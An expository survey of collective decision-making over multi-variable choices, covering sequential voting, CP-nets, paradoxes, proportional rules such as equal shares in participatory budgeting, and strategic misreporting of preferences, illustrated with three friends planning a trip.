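To respect the exam, the program must make Cai's private requirement a constraint that all three users share. Ana's and Ben's top score for a coast trip then drops from 10 to 9, but the coast still wins, and June is the only month left for it. The friends choose the same trip if they vote on the month first, because the best May trip is now to the town, which Ana scores at 2 and Ben at 1. Cai scores the June coast trip at 4, whereas the trip chosen without the shared constraint was impossible for Cai.

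The program also has to look ahead when it applies shared constraints. If the coast is sold out in June as well, the program must remove it before the group votes on the place. Otherwise the group could choose a place with no available month. Somebody also has to decide which private requirements to accept, since users could gain by exaggerating them.

### Which properties carry over

Cornelio, Pini and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Voting in Multi-agent Soft Constraint Aggregation*, summarise a 2019 journal article on whether ten desirable properties of the local rules carry over to the whole procedure when each user's constraints form a tree. The last column of the table shows whether the whole procedure has a property if all the local rules have it.

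| Property | Meaning | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | It doesn't matter which user holds which preferences | Yes |
| Consistency | If two separate groups choose the same outcome, so does the combined group | Yes |
| Monotonicity | A winner still wins after users move it up their rankings | Yes |
| Non-dictatorship | No user gets a favourite outcome every time | Yes |
| Efficiency | The users do not all prefer some other outcome to the winner | Only if all users have the same single favourite |
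| Condorcet consistency | A Condorcet winner wins if there is one | No |
| Neutrality | The rule treats all outcomes alike | No |
| Participation | No user does better by staying away | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The choice between two outcomes depends only on how users rank those two | No |
| Strategy-proofness | No user gains by reporting false preferences | No |

In the opposite direction, Cornelio and colleagues report that if the whole procedure has any of the ten properties, every local rule has it too. Users may disagree about only one variable, and the procedure then amounts to a vote on that variable, so any flaw in that local rule is also a flaw in the whole procedure. The claim is too strong for non-dictatorship. If Ana alone chooses the place and everybody votes on the month, Ana dictates one local rule but not the trip. Dalla Pozza and colleagues had earlier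 proved a weaker, correct result: if the whole procedure is non-dictatorial, at least one local rule must be too.

The guarantee of efficiency is weak because it requires all members to have the same favourite, and such a group hardly needs a voting procedure. When favourites differ, even a simple case can go wrong. Suppose five people vote by plurality, first between the coast and the town and then among May, June, July and August. Three of them want the town, one in May, one in June and one in August. The other two want the coast in May. The town wins by three votes to two. If the two who wanted the coast think July is the least bad month for the town, July gets two votes and each of the other months gets one. The group goes to the town in July, although all five may prefer the coast in May to that outcome.

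Participation fails for a similar reason. Two travellers disagree about the place but both want to go in May either way, and a tie goes to the coast. A third traveller likes the town in June best, the coast in May second, and the town in May least. The third traveller's vote for the town breaks the tie, but the other two then choose May, so the group takes the trip the third traveller likes least. If the third traveller had abstained, the group would have gone to the coast in May.

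### Missing the Condorcet winner

The published counterexample to Condorcet consistency doesn't quite work. It has five users, and the sequential winner loses to another outcome by four votes to one. But the majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner that sequential voting could have failed to elect.

A smaller example shows how voting on one feature at a time can eliminate the Condorcet winner. Three travellers have different favourites: the town in June, the town in May, and the coast in May. All three put the coast in June second. It beats each of the other trips by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. But in a vote on the place, the first two travellers choose the town because their favourites are there, which eliminates the coast in June. Voting on the month first also eliminates it, since two of the three favourites are in May.

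This example also contradicts a theorem in Dalla Pozza and colleagues' first paper and in Cornelio's thesis that a Condorcet winner always wins every local majority vote. The proof assumes that the same majority prefers the winner to all its rivals. A Condorcet winner needs only a majority against each rival, and these majorities can differ, as they do here.

### A change that should not matter

The counterexample for independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Dalla Pozza and colleagues published in 2011, has seven users and two variables. In terms of the trip, the users' levels are:

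| Outcome | Users 1 and 2 | Users 3 to 5 | Users 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast in May | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coast in June | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Town in May | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Town in June | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

(In the original, each of users 3 to 7 also has one further favourite that nobody else likes. These extra outcomes don't affect the result.)

The local rule is approval voting, in which each user approves the values that can still lead to their best outcome. The users vote on the place first. Users 1 to 5 approve the coast and users 6 and 7 approve the town, so the coast wins by five to two. With the coast chosen, users 1 and 2 approve May and the other five approve June, so the winning outcome is the coast in June.

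If users 1 and 2 swap their levels for the coast in May and the town in June, they still prefer the coast in June to the town in May, by 0.7 to 0.5. The other users' levels stay the same. But users 1 and 2 now approve the town in the first vote, which the town wins by four to three. In the second vote, they approve June and the other five approve May, so the winner is the town in May.

The change concerned only two trips, neither of which won either time, but it replaced the winner with a trip that five of the seven users like less. If the users had approved whole trips instead, the coast in June would have won both times, with three approvals against two for each of its closest rivals.

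### How good are the winners?

Cornelio and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much users lose on average, which proofs that a procedure can fail do not show. They simulated 25 voters with random fuzzy constraints over five variables with five values each, which makes 3,125 outcomes. For each voter, they subtracted the level of the group's choice from the level of the voter's own best outcome. The table gives the average of these distances, on the scale from 0 to 1.

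| Rule | Distance, one vote on whole outcomes | Distance, sequential | Seconds saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.422 | 0.437 | −0.009 |
| Approval | 0.385 | 0.383 | −0.009 |
| Borda | 0.397 | 0.431 | 17.0 |
| Copeland | 0.409 | 0.462 | 834.8 |

The published table doesn't give a unit for the times, but Cornelio's thesis reports times of the same order, in seconds, for a related test. Sequential voting therefore saves almost 14 minutes with Copeland's rule. For each voter, the program compares ten pairs of values for each of the five variables, instead of the 4.9 million pairs of outcomes it has to compare in a single vote. Sequential voting saves no time with plurality and approval, because they need only the voters' best outcomes, which a program can find quickly when the constraints form a tree.

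Voting sequentially lowers the quality of the result, increasing distance by about 8% for Borda and 13% for Copeland. Dalla Pozza and colleagues had concluded from similar tests that voters are just as satisfied with the sequential winner, and the thesis describes voters as "almost equally satisfied".

That conclusion depends on how one measures satisfaction. The thesis reports an earlier run of the test in which the voters' own best outcomes had an average level of about 0.48, while the winners had average levels of only 0.05 to 0.10. The distances were similar because all the winners were close to the bottom of the scale. But the Copeland winner's average level fell by about half, from 0.096 in a single vote to 0.047 in a sequential vote.

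The low levels come from the way the researchers generated the constraints. Each voter has four constraints between pairs of variables, and each constraint gives 20% of the pairs of values a level of 0. An outcome avoids all four zeros with a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so each voter rejects roughly 59% of the outcomes. With 25 such voters, there is almost never an outcome that everybody accepts. If the zeros stood for real requirements like Cai's exam, almost none of the test groups would have a possible trip.

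Both kinds of vote gave better results when voters agreed more, but the single vote improved more than voting in sequence. Dalla Pozza and colleagues divided 30 voters into blocs with identical preferences and used the Borda count. With 30 different voters, the distance was 0.30 in a single vote and 0.31 in sequence. With two blocs, it was 0.10 and 0.14.

Cornelio also used real hotel ratings from TripAdvisor, with similar results. The five variables were overall quality, rooms, location, cleanliness and front desk. Each variable's value was one of six hotels, so an outcome could combine the location of one hotel with the cleanliness of another. The ratings had no links between variables either, so the test did not cover the interdependent preferences that make sequential voting risky.

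The order of the variables had little effect on average satisfaction in the simulations. The average level of the winner differed by about 1.5% between two random orders. The thesis doesn't specify what this is a percentage of. If it means 0.015 on the scale from 0 to 1, the difference is a fifth to a third of the winners' average level. One voter's satisfaction can also change a lot while the average over all voters barely changes.

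### Paradoxes of separate votes

Voters often have to answer several referendum questions on the same day, each without knowing the results of the others. The winning answers can form a combination that nobody voted for. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces this multiple-election paradox to a 1998 paper by Steven Brams and colleagues.

Endriss (2021), in *Further Topics in Voting*, gives a case with 13 voters and three proposals. Three voters want only the first proposal, three want only the second, and three want only the third. Of the other four, one wants all three proposals and the rest each want a different pair. Each proposal gets six votes in favour and seven against, so all three fail, although every voter wanted at least one.

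This result may still be a reasonable compromise, because nine of the 13 voters disagree with it on only one question. The paradox does more harm when the questions depend on each other. Suppose three residents are voting on a pool, a library and a park. One wants the pool and the library, another the pool and the park, and the third the library and the park. All three residents prefer any two projects to one, but they rank building all three last because it would raise taxes so much. In separate votes, each project gets two votes out of three, so the town builds all three.

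Sequential voting prevents this. If the pool comes first, it passes by two votes to one. If the library passes too, all three residents vote against the park, and if the library fails, they all vote for the park. Either way the town builds two projects. But whichever project comes first on the agenda is certain to be built, so whoever sets the order has some control over the result.

Some paradoxes remain even if the questions are independent. In Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, most voters would prefer the opposite of the result on every question. Five voters are enough:

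| Voter | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes |

"Yes" wins each question by three to two. But voters 1, 2 and 3, a majority of the five, each disagree with two of the three results. If they care equally about all the questions, they would prefer "no" on all three. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) describes this as a tension between the majority on each topic and the majority between complete proposals. Voting on the questions in sequence would not change the results, because no voter's answer depends on an earlier result.

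### One order for everybody

Assuming separable preferences avoids the paradoxes caused by linked questions, but this assumption is unrealistic for most decisions. Lang and Xia found a weaker condition. It requires a single order of the variables, x₁, x₂, …, xₚ, such that once the group has fixed the variables before a given one, no user's preference about that variable depends on the ones after it. In CP-net terms, every arrow in every user's network must point forwards along this order. Researchers call such a profile O-legal, where O is the order.

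The friends' preferences meet this condition if the friends vote on the place first. Ana and Ben prefer the coast in both months and Cai prefers the town in both, so they can all vote on the place without guessing the month. The condition fails if they vote on the month first, which is why Cai voted for May in the hope of going to the town.

If each variable has two values, the number of users is odd, and their preferences are strict, the condition also guarantees that majority votes in sequence find the Condorcet winner if there is one. Suppose the coast in June would win every head-to-head vote. Then a majority prefers it to the town in June, and because nobody's view of the place depends on the month, the same majority votes for the coast in the first step. The coast in June also beats the coast in May, so June wins the second step. The condition doesn't prevent Anscombe's paradox, but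 when the paradox occurs, there is no Condorcet winner.

In the earlier example where the procedure misses the Condorcet winner, the second traveller wants the town in May or else the coast in June. That traveller's choices of month and place depend on each other, so no voting order lets each choice depend only on earlier ones. Soft constraints have no direction, so the group can still vote in any order, but it loses the guarantee.

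Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2008), in *Voting on Multiattribute Domains with Cyclic Preferential Dependencies*, call the restriction severe, even when the users' preferences determine the order. For example, suppose all 24 strict rankings of the four trips are equally likely. Half of them fit the order with the place first, and half fit the order with the month first. The chance that at least one of the orders suits all the users is then about 21% for three users and 0.2% for ten. Real users are more alike than that, since most people choose a main course before the wine. A designer can improve the odds by merging two variables that depend on each other into one, but users then have a longer list of values to vote on.

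### Voting on whole outcomes with CP-nets

A group can also leave its members' CP-nets unchanged and use each one to vote on pairs of complete outcomes. Researchers call such a collection an mCP-net, where m is the number of users. Lukasiewicz and Malizia call this method global voting and point out that it avoids the paradoxes of sequential voting without requiring a shared order. Global voting is difficult to compute because even for a single user it can be hard to tell whether one outcome is better than another.

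Lukasiewicz and Malizia studied Pareto voting, which requires all users to agree, and majority voting. Their results apply to CP-nets that have no loops and two values per variable, and in which the chains of improving flips needed for a comparison are not too long.

| Question | Pareto voting | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Does outcome A beat outcome B? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is A unbeaten? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
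| Is there any unbeaten outcome? | Always yes | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does A beat all other outcomes? | Easy (logarithmic memory) | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there an outcome that beats all others? | Easy (polynomial time) | At least as hard as Π₂ᵖ |

An NP-complete question is among the hardest questions for which a program can quickly check evidence for a "yes". Here, the evidence that A beats B is a chain of improving flips for each user who prefers A. For a co-NP-complete question, such as whether A is unbeaten, a program can quickly check evidence for a "no", such as an outcome that beats A. The classes Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ contain questions with one search inside another. To find an unbeaten outcome, for instance, a program may have to go through the candidates and search for a rival to each. Researchers believe that these questions are harder than NP-complete ones. The labels describe relative difficulty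 and do not prove that any of the problems needs exponential time.

Pareto voting is easier because one dissenting user is enough to stop an outcome from beating another. An outcome that beats all the others must be every user's favourite. A program can easily find each user's favourite in a loop-free CP-net and check whether they are all the same. An unbeaten outcome always exists because preferences shared by every user cannot form a cycle like the majority cycle of coast, town and mountains.

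These easy answers are not very useful to a group that disagrees, because Pareto voting can leave every outcome unbeaten, as it does with the friends' four trips. For most of the questions, researchers previously knew only that exponential time was enough to answer them. The new results place these questions in much lower complexity classes, but also confirm an earlier conjecture that finding the winner under majority voting is harder than NP and co-NP. Sequential voting finds its winner in polynomial time if the users' CP-nets all fit the same order of features.

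### Merging CP-nets into one

A system that has to answer many questions about a group's preferences may do better to merge the users' CP-nets once and work with the result. Cornelio's thesis does this with a probabilistic CP-net, in which the probability of each preference is the share of users who hold it. The users' CP-nets must again fit one order. The thesis describes four methods for finding a winner from the merged network. When each variable has two values, one of these methods gives the same winner as sequential majority voting. In simulations, the merged network and a direct vote of the users agreed more than 90% of the time on whether the group preferred one outcome to another.

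In *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets*, Ali, Yang and Zilles (2024) look for a single ordinary CP-net that disagrees with the users as little as possible. They count disagreements only on swaps, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in one variable, because a CP-net ranks such pairs directly. The friends' example has four swaps. Cai's CP-net disagrees with Ana's and Ben's on all of them, so using Ana's as the merged CP-net gives four disagreements and using Cai's gives eight. Four is the lowest possible total, but choosing Ana's CP-net ignores Cai's preferences completely.

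In larger groups, the best merged CP-net can be too big to write down. Suppose each of 20 users has a preferred month that depends on a different yes-or-no feature of the trip. Each user's table has two rows, for a total of 40. The best merged table may have to list every combination of the 20 features, which takes 2²⁰ rows, or more than a million. No algorithm can avoid this, because the output itself is that long. The problem comes from the number of users, and for any fixed number Ali and colleagues give a method that takes time proportional to the size of the input.

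The simplest approximation is to use the CP-net of the user who disagrees least with the others in total. This always gives less than twice the minimum number of disagreements. The user closest to the best merged CP-net can disagree with another user on a swap only if one of the two disagrees with the merged CP-net on it. That user's total disagreement with the others is therefore at most the minimum total plus the user's own distance from the merged CP-net, counted once for each other user. This sum is less than twice the minimum because no other user is closer to the merged CP-net. No method that only picks one of the users' CP-nets can guarantee a factor below 2 in general, but the factor falls to 4/3 if the CP-nets meet a certain symmetry condition.

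Ali and colleagues also propose a better algorithm. For each variable, it builds the best possible table for each set of parents that a user has given that variable, then keeps the table with the fewest disagreements. The result never has more disagreements than the best of the users' own tables. In one family of examples, the algorithm is optimal, while the simpler method's disagreements come arbitrarily close to twice the minimum. Ali and colleagues leave open whether the algorithm always stays within a factor of 4/3 of the minimum.

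## Giving minorities a fair share when decisions constrain each other

Suppose ten people have to settle ten yes-or-no issues. Six want a yes on every issue, and the other four want a no. If they decide each issue by majority vote, whether all at once or in sequence, the six win all ten votes. In a proportional outcome, the six would get their way on about six issues and the four on about four.

Two of the rules for whole outcomes come close to this. If a voter's score is the number of issues that go their way, the Nash product gives the two blocs exactly six and four issues, while least misery gives them five each. But real groups rarely split into two solid blocs, so researchers have tried to define what any group of like-minded voters can claim.

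### What a group can claim

The definitions are called justified representation and come from research on electing committees. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro, 2024) compares two versions for yes-or-no issues and other public decisions. Let n be the number of voters, m the number of issues, G a group of voters, and T a set of issues on which all members of G agree.

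- The agreement version requires that at least one member of G gets their way on at least (|G|/n) × |T| issues.
- The cohesiveness version applies only if |G|/n is at least |T|/m. At least one member must then get their way on at least |T| issues.

Both versions give four issues to the four voters who always say no, but they differ when a group agrees on less. Suppose the four all say no to issues 1 to 5 but disagree among themselves about the rest. The agreement version gives them 40% of those five issues, which is two. Under the cohesiveness version they can still claim four, because a group with 40% of the voters needs to agree on only four of the ten issues to claim four.

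When one member of a group is guaranteed a benefit, the remaining members are still a group with a slightly smaller claim, so the same guarantee applies to them. Skowron (2026), in *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities*, uses this argument to show that the group does reasonably well on average. In participatory budgeting, if a group can claim projects worth α to its members, their average benefit is at least (α − u)/2, where u is the highest value any voter gives to a single project.

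Sometimes no outcome satisfies the cohesiveness version, even when the issues are independent. However, Chingoma and colleagues use the method of equal shares to prove that a group can always get within one issue of its claim when the issues are independent yes-or-no questions.

### Buying decisions with equal budgets

The method of equal shares gives every voter the same amount of virtual money, which they can spend only on decisions they agree with. In the ten-voter case, each voter gets 10 coins (one per issue) and each decision costs 10 coins (one per voter). The supporters of a decision split its price equally, and the method always buys the decision that costs each supporter least.

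1. A yes costs each of the six voters 10/6 ≈ 1.67 coins. A no costs each of the four voters 10/4 = 2.5 coins. The method therefore buys a yes.
2. The same comparison holds for the next five purchases. After six issues, each of the six voters has spent 6 × 1.67 = 10 coins and has nothing left.
3. The four voters still have 10 coins each. They buy a no on the remaining four issues, at 2.5 coins each per issue, and everybody's money is gone.

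The majority always buys first here, but each purchase uses up some of its money. In a majority vote, by contrast, the six can outvote the four as easily on the tenth issue as on the first.

The method doesn't determine which six issues go to the majority, since a yes costs the same on all of them. Yes-or-no ballots also don't record how much voters care about each issue, so if the program breaks ties in agenda order, the majority gets issues 1 to 6 even if issue 1 is the only one the minority really cares about.

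The coins also don't always cover every issue. With nine issues, each voter starts with 9 coins. The six buy five issues and have 4 coins left between them, while the four buy three issues and have 6 left. Neither side can afford the ninth issue, so the group needs another way to settle it.

### When one decision rules out another

Now suppose two residents are deciding whether to build a pool and whether to build a library, and exactly one must be built. One resident wants only the pool and the other wants only the library. Each is half of the voters, so under either version each can claim one of the two issues. But building one means rejecting the other, so one resident gets their way on both issues and the other on neither. No possible outcome satisfies the definition.

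Chingoma and colleagues repair the definition by limiting who may complain. A group has grounds to object to an outcome only if it can name a set of issues S that meets these conditions:

- All members of the group agree on the issues in S.
- The outcome goes against them on every issue in S.
- Reversing the decisions on S, and changing nothing else, gives a feasible outcome.
- S is no larger than the group's share.

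If the town builds the pool, the resident who wants the library would have to reverse both decisions to get it, but is entitled to only one. The resident therefore has no grounds to object. Either building satisfies the repaired definition, so the definition can now be met, but the resident who loses still gets nothing.

It also doesn't work for all constraints. Suppose both residents want to accept a first issue, which the law forbids, and they disagree about a second. Each can claim one issue. Whoever loses on the second issue gets nothing, and reversing that decision would be feasible, so every outcome leaves one of them with a valid complaint. Chingoma and colleagues therefore look at constraints that don't settle any issue in advance. Under such constraints, the repaired cohesiveness version can always be satisfied if there are only two feasible outcomes, or if there are at most three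 issues, all of them yes-or-no.

With more issues, it can fail again. The counterexample has eight issues and four voters. The constraints tie issues 1 and 2 together as a small package and issues 3 to 8 as a large one, so the voters can only accept or reject each package as a whole. Each voter wants a different one of the four combinations, so whatever they choose together, one voter loses on both packages. As a quarter of the voters, that person can claim two of the eight issues, which is the size of the small package. But if the decision on the small package is reversed, another voter loses on both packages and can make the same claim. Even a guarantee that allows each group of voters to fall one issue short of its claim fails here.

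### Which constraints allow a guarantee

In *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making*, Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron (2023) avoid this endless series of complaints with a stricter test of what a group can claim. A group can claim ℓ decisions if, whichever decisions the other voters keep from the current outcome, either there is still room for ℓ decisions that the group agrees on, or the group's share of the voters is larger than ℓ/(t + ℓ), where t is the number of decisions the others keep.

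Suppose the outcome in the ten-voter case is yes on every issue, and four voters ask for four issues. If the others hold six or fewer, there is room for those four issues. If the others hold seven, there isn't, but the claim stands because four of the combined eleven is about 36%, less than the four voters' 40% share of the electorate. A claim to five issues fails because the others can hold six, and five of the combined eleven is about 45%.

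With the two packages, the others can block a voter completely by holding one issue from each package. A single voter's share is 1/4, which is less than 1/3, so that voter can't claim even one issue. Partly because such claims fail the test, an outcome that satisfies the definition always exists, whatever the constraints.

Finding such an outcome with a practical rule is harder. Masařík and colleagues adapted two well-known committee rules and proved that they satisfy strong forms of proportionality if and only if the constraints form a matroid. In a matroid, if one feasible set of choices is larger than another, some choice from the larger set can always be added to the smaller one. Roughly, every choice takes up the same amount of room. Committees of a fixed size, independent issues and simple gender quotas fit this description, but a budget does not. If a town with a €10 budget has chosen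 one €10 project, it can't add either of two €5 projects, although it could afford those two together.

The same boundary appears when voters submit rankings. *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* (Kwacz, Papasotiropoulos and Skowron, 2026) extends a rule that repeatedly picks a candidate for the group with the strongest unmet claim. The extended rule is always proportional when the constraints form a matroid. For every other kind of constraint, the paper constructs an election in which the rule is not proportional.

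They also show why a designer can't run a proportional vote first and apply the constraints afterwards. Suppose the group must choose one option from each of several pairs. A bloc of 51% ranks all the first options above all the second options, and the other 49% do the reverse. Some proportional rules would produce a combined ranking that alternates between the blocs: first option of pair 1, second option of pair 1, first option of pair 2, and so on. A program that goes down this list and takes whatever is still allowed picks the first option of pair 1, skips the second, and continues this way through every pair, giving the 49% nothing.

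Rules such as "accept the cycle path only if we accept the bridge" don't form a matroid either. For these, Chingoma and colleagues prove approximate guarantees that depend on a number k, the largest number of issues that a single change can affect, including the changed issue itself. They adapt three methods:

- Equal shares charges more for a decision that forces others, in proportion to the number of issues it settles.
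- An auction starts from any feasible outcome and lets groups pay to reverse decisions, at a higher price each time. Voters who paid for a reversed decision get their money back.
- Local search keeps making feasible changes that raise a total score. A voter's first favourable decision adds 1 to the score, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on.

For the four voters, whose proportional share is four issues, the proofs guarantee at least these numbers:

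| One change affects at most | Equal shares | Auction | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 issues | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 issues | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 issues | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The figures for equal shares hold only when every issue is yes-or-no. The figures for the auction and local search apply only if every voter's own ballot satisfies the constraints, and the auction figures are for a version that caps what each group can buy.

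A particular group can do much better than these worst cases. Suppose the ten issues come in five pairs, and both issues in a pair must get the same answer. Under equal shares, each pair costs 20 coins, so the six buy three pairs and the four buy two, which is the four's full share. If the issues instead come in three packages of three and one single issue, the six buy the single issue and one package, and the four buy one package. Neither side can afford the last package, so the four get either three issues or six, depending on how it is decided.

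Checking whether an outcome is fair can take a lot of computation. For the repaired cohesiveness version, Chingoma and colleagues give a method whose running time grows with dᵐ × c³ × m × n, where d is the largest number of options for any issue and c is the number of feasible outcomes. With ten voters and ten yes-or-no issues, the method takes about 800 million steps if 20 outcomes are feasible and about 110 trillion if all 1,024 are. The check is therefore practical mainly when constraints rule out nearly all outcomes, as they may when a group configures a product on a tight budget.

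### Equal shares in city budgets

Most of the practical experience with equal shares comes from participatory budgeting, where the shared constraint is the total amount of money. Each voter gets an equal part of the budget, and a project wins only if its supporters can pay for it. If voters can give points, the method looks for a price q per point that covers the project's cost c:

c = sum over all voters i of min( q × uᵢ, bᵢ ),

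where uᵢ is the number of points voter i gives the project and bᵢ is the money voter i has left. Suppose a project costs €12 and has 2 points from Ana and 1 from Ben. If both have enough money, q is €4, so Ana pays €8 and Ben pays €4. If Ana has only €6 left, q rises to €6 and they pay €6 each. The method buys the project with the lowest q, updates everybody's money and repeats.

Three towns used the method in 2023, and a Swiss foundation used an extended version in 2025:

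| Place | Money | Voters | Projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wieliczka, Poland | PLN 1,000,000 | 6,586 | 30 of 64 |
| Aarau, Switzerland | CHF 50,000 | about 1,800 | 17 of 33 |
| Świecie, Poland | PLN 1,070,000 | 2,553 | 17 of 22 |
| Winterthur, Switzerland | CHF 378,901 | 38 | 43 of 121 |

Wieliczka was the first municipality to use equal shares. In *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, Flis, Faliszewski, Peters and colleagues (2023) compared the result with what the usual method would have produced from the same ballots. The usual method funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Under equal shares, 18% of voters got none of the projects they voted for, compared with 28% under the usual method. The average voter got 1.61 of their projects instead of 1.47, and the southern part of the municipality got projects that it would otherwise have missed. The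 team included researchers who helped develop equal shares, and the comparison assumes that people would have voted the same way under the usual method.

The method had trouble spending the whole budget. About half of the voters chose only one project, and if it lost, their money couldn't fund any other. The program therefore raised each voter's virtual share from PLN 151 to PLN 313, where the winning projects cost almost exactly the real budget. Some projects lost narrowly. The supporters of one PLN 50,000 project had PLN 49,998 left after paying for more popular ones.

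Świecie responded to this experience by requiring every voter to choose at least three projects. According to *Świecie 2023*, it also excluded any project whose share of the votes was less than a third of its share of the budget. One project was excluded because 14.7% of voters supported it and it cost 48.2% of the budget.

In Aarau, each voter distributed 10 points among at least three projects. Most of the winning projects cost little relative to the points they received. *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* reports that the winners came from all the city's districts, whereas funding the projects with the most points would have selected only city-wide projects and ones in the central district.

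In simulations with voting data from Warsaw, *Higher and more equal voter satisfaction* found that equal shares, which spreads the money more widely, would fund more of the projects the average voter had voted for than the usual method, but would put slightly less money into them. A city that cares mainly about how much money goes to projects people want could reasonably prefer the usual method.

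The Winterthur committee of 38 residents gave virtual money to groups as well as individuals. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how the residents chose eight goals for cultural funding and judged the proposals against them in small groups before voting individually. Each funded project had a "voting receipt" listing how much of its cost individuals and groups had covered. An AI system could explain its decisions to users in the same way, since equal shares already produces these figures.

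Real budgets often have constraints besides a limit on total spending. Kwacz and colleagues mention that Katowice restricts the choice of conflicting projects and that Amsterdam sets separate limits for neighbourhoods. The standard version of equal shares doesn't cover such rules, and Masařík and colleagues left open whether it could be extended to them. Skowron has since extended it for voters who give numerical scores. In his version, voters receive their virtual money gradually. The program finds the moment when the projects they could afford would together break a constraint, stops just before it, and buys the projects that are affordable at that point. It then removes the remaining projects that no longer fit the constraints and continues.

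### When a proportional split is the wrong aim

A group can divide decisions proportionally only if it has enough of them, and the three friends' trip has just two. Cai is a third of the group, so Cai's proportional share is two-thirds of a decision. Under equal shares, each friend gets 2 coins and each decision costs 3. All three friends' favourite trips are in May, so each pays 1 coin for that month. Ana and Ben then have 2 coins between them, which is too few for the coast, and Cai has 1, which is too few for the town. If they settle the place by majority, they go to the coast in May, which Cai scores at 0.

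The method even counts May toward Cai's fair share, although Cai wanted May only in the town. For a single trip, the friends do better with a rule that compares whole trips, such as least misery or the Nash product. If they travel together three years in a row, a proportional share makes more sense, because Cai can choose one of the three trips.

The same problem arises if the ten issues form a single package that the group must accept or reject as a whole. The package costs 100 coins, but the six have 60 and the four have 40, so neither group can buy it. The repaired definitions don't help either, because only a unanimous group could claim all ten issues, so nobody can object even if the four get everything. A majority vote is easier to defend here than a rule that can't choose.

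The designer should make safety requirements hard constraints before anybody votes. Suppose two of the ten issues are whether to install smoke alarms and whether to keep the fire exits clear. Equal shares ignores what an issue is about, so the four could get both measures rejected.

The designer must still decide who pays for the two safety decisions, since the six wanted a yes anyway. If these decisions are free and everyone keeps 10 coins, the six buy six of the other eight issues and the four get only two. If the six have to pay for them, they can afford only four more issues and the four get four. If the designer removes both issues from the agenda and gives everyone 8 coins, the six buy four issues, the four buy three, and one remains open. Removing them seems fairest because smoke alarms protect all ten people, but the designer has to choose before seeing the ballots.

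## Misreported preferences and bribery

Every rule described so far takes the users' reports at face value. Manipulation means reporting false preferences to get an outcome one truly prefers, and in a small group it can be very easy. Suppose the coast has sold out for May, which leaves the friends with three trips:

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cai | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast in June | 9 | 9 | 4 | **22** | 4 |
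| Town in May | 2 | 1 | 10 | 13 | 1 |
| Town in June | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | **6** |

If the friends add up the scores, the coast in June wins. But if Cai reports 0 for the coast in June and 10 for the town in June, the totals become 18 and 22. The friends then go to the town in June, and Cai gets a trip worth 6 instead of 4.

Under least misery, honest reports select the town in June, but Ana can gain by lying. If she reports 3 for it instead of 6, the coast in June has the highest minimum score, and she gets a trip worth 9 to her instead of 6. The Nash product can also be manipulated, since Cai can change its winner by reporting 2 instead of 4 for the coast in June.

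Once one user lies, the others have a reason to lie too. When scores are summed, Ana can counter Cai's lie by reporting 10 for the coast in June and 0 for the town in June, which puts the coast ahead again by 19 to 16. If everybody exaggerates, adding up scores amounts to counting votes, and the group no longer learns how strongly anyone feels. The result can be even worse under least misery. If Ana gives the town in June a 0 and Cai gives the coast in June a 0, the town in May wins with a minimum of 1, even though Ana and Ben both like that trip least and Ben reported his scores honestly.

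Some writers on democracy see little harm in misreported preferences. In a plurality election, supporters of a third candidate with no chance of winning may switch to one of the two leaders, which might produce the same winner as a runoff. Conitzer and Walsh answer in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that a widely liked candidate can lose simply because everybody expects it, and the result then hides how popular that candidate was. Well-informed voters also gain an advantage over others, and everyone spends effort on tactics.

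### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that almost no voting rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no user can ever gain by lying. Their theorem applies to rules that meet these conditions:

- The rule always picks exactly one winner and does not use chance.
- There are at least three outcomes, and each of them wins for some profile.
- Users may have any ranking of the outcomes.

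Every such rule is either a dictatorship, in which one fixed user's favourite always wins, or open to manipulation in at least one profile. Many profiles may still be safe from manipulation. For example, if the friends vote on the three trips by plurality, Ana and Ben get their favourite and Cai cannot change the result.

The theorem is about rankings, but collecting scores does not get around it. If a user changes their scores but not their ranking, a strategy-proof rule must keep the same winner. If the winner changed from x to y, the user would prefer the same one of the two under both sets of scores, and could gain by reporting whichever set selects it. Leaving ties aside, a strategy-proof rule therefore uses only the rankings and ignores the strength of preferences. Ana's lie above exploits a rule that does use the strength of preferences, since it changes her scores but not her ranking.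 Cai's lie also works with a 9 for the town in June, which keeps Cai's ranking intact too.

### Lying in sequential voting

A majority vote between two values is strategy-proof, because voting for the value one likes less can only help it win. Sequential voting on variables with two values consists entirely of such votes, but Dalla Pozza and colleagues show that users can still manipulate it. Their example has three users, whose levels are as follows when translated into trips:

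| Outcome | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast in May | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Coast in June | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Town in May | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Town in June | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The users vote on the place first. Users 1 and 2 have their best trips at the coast, so the coast wins by two to one. Users 2 and 3 then prefer June at the coast, so the group goes there in June, which user 1 rates at 0.8.

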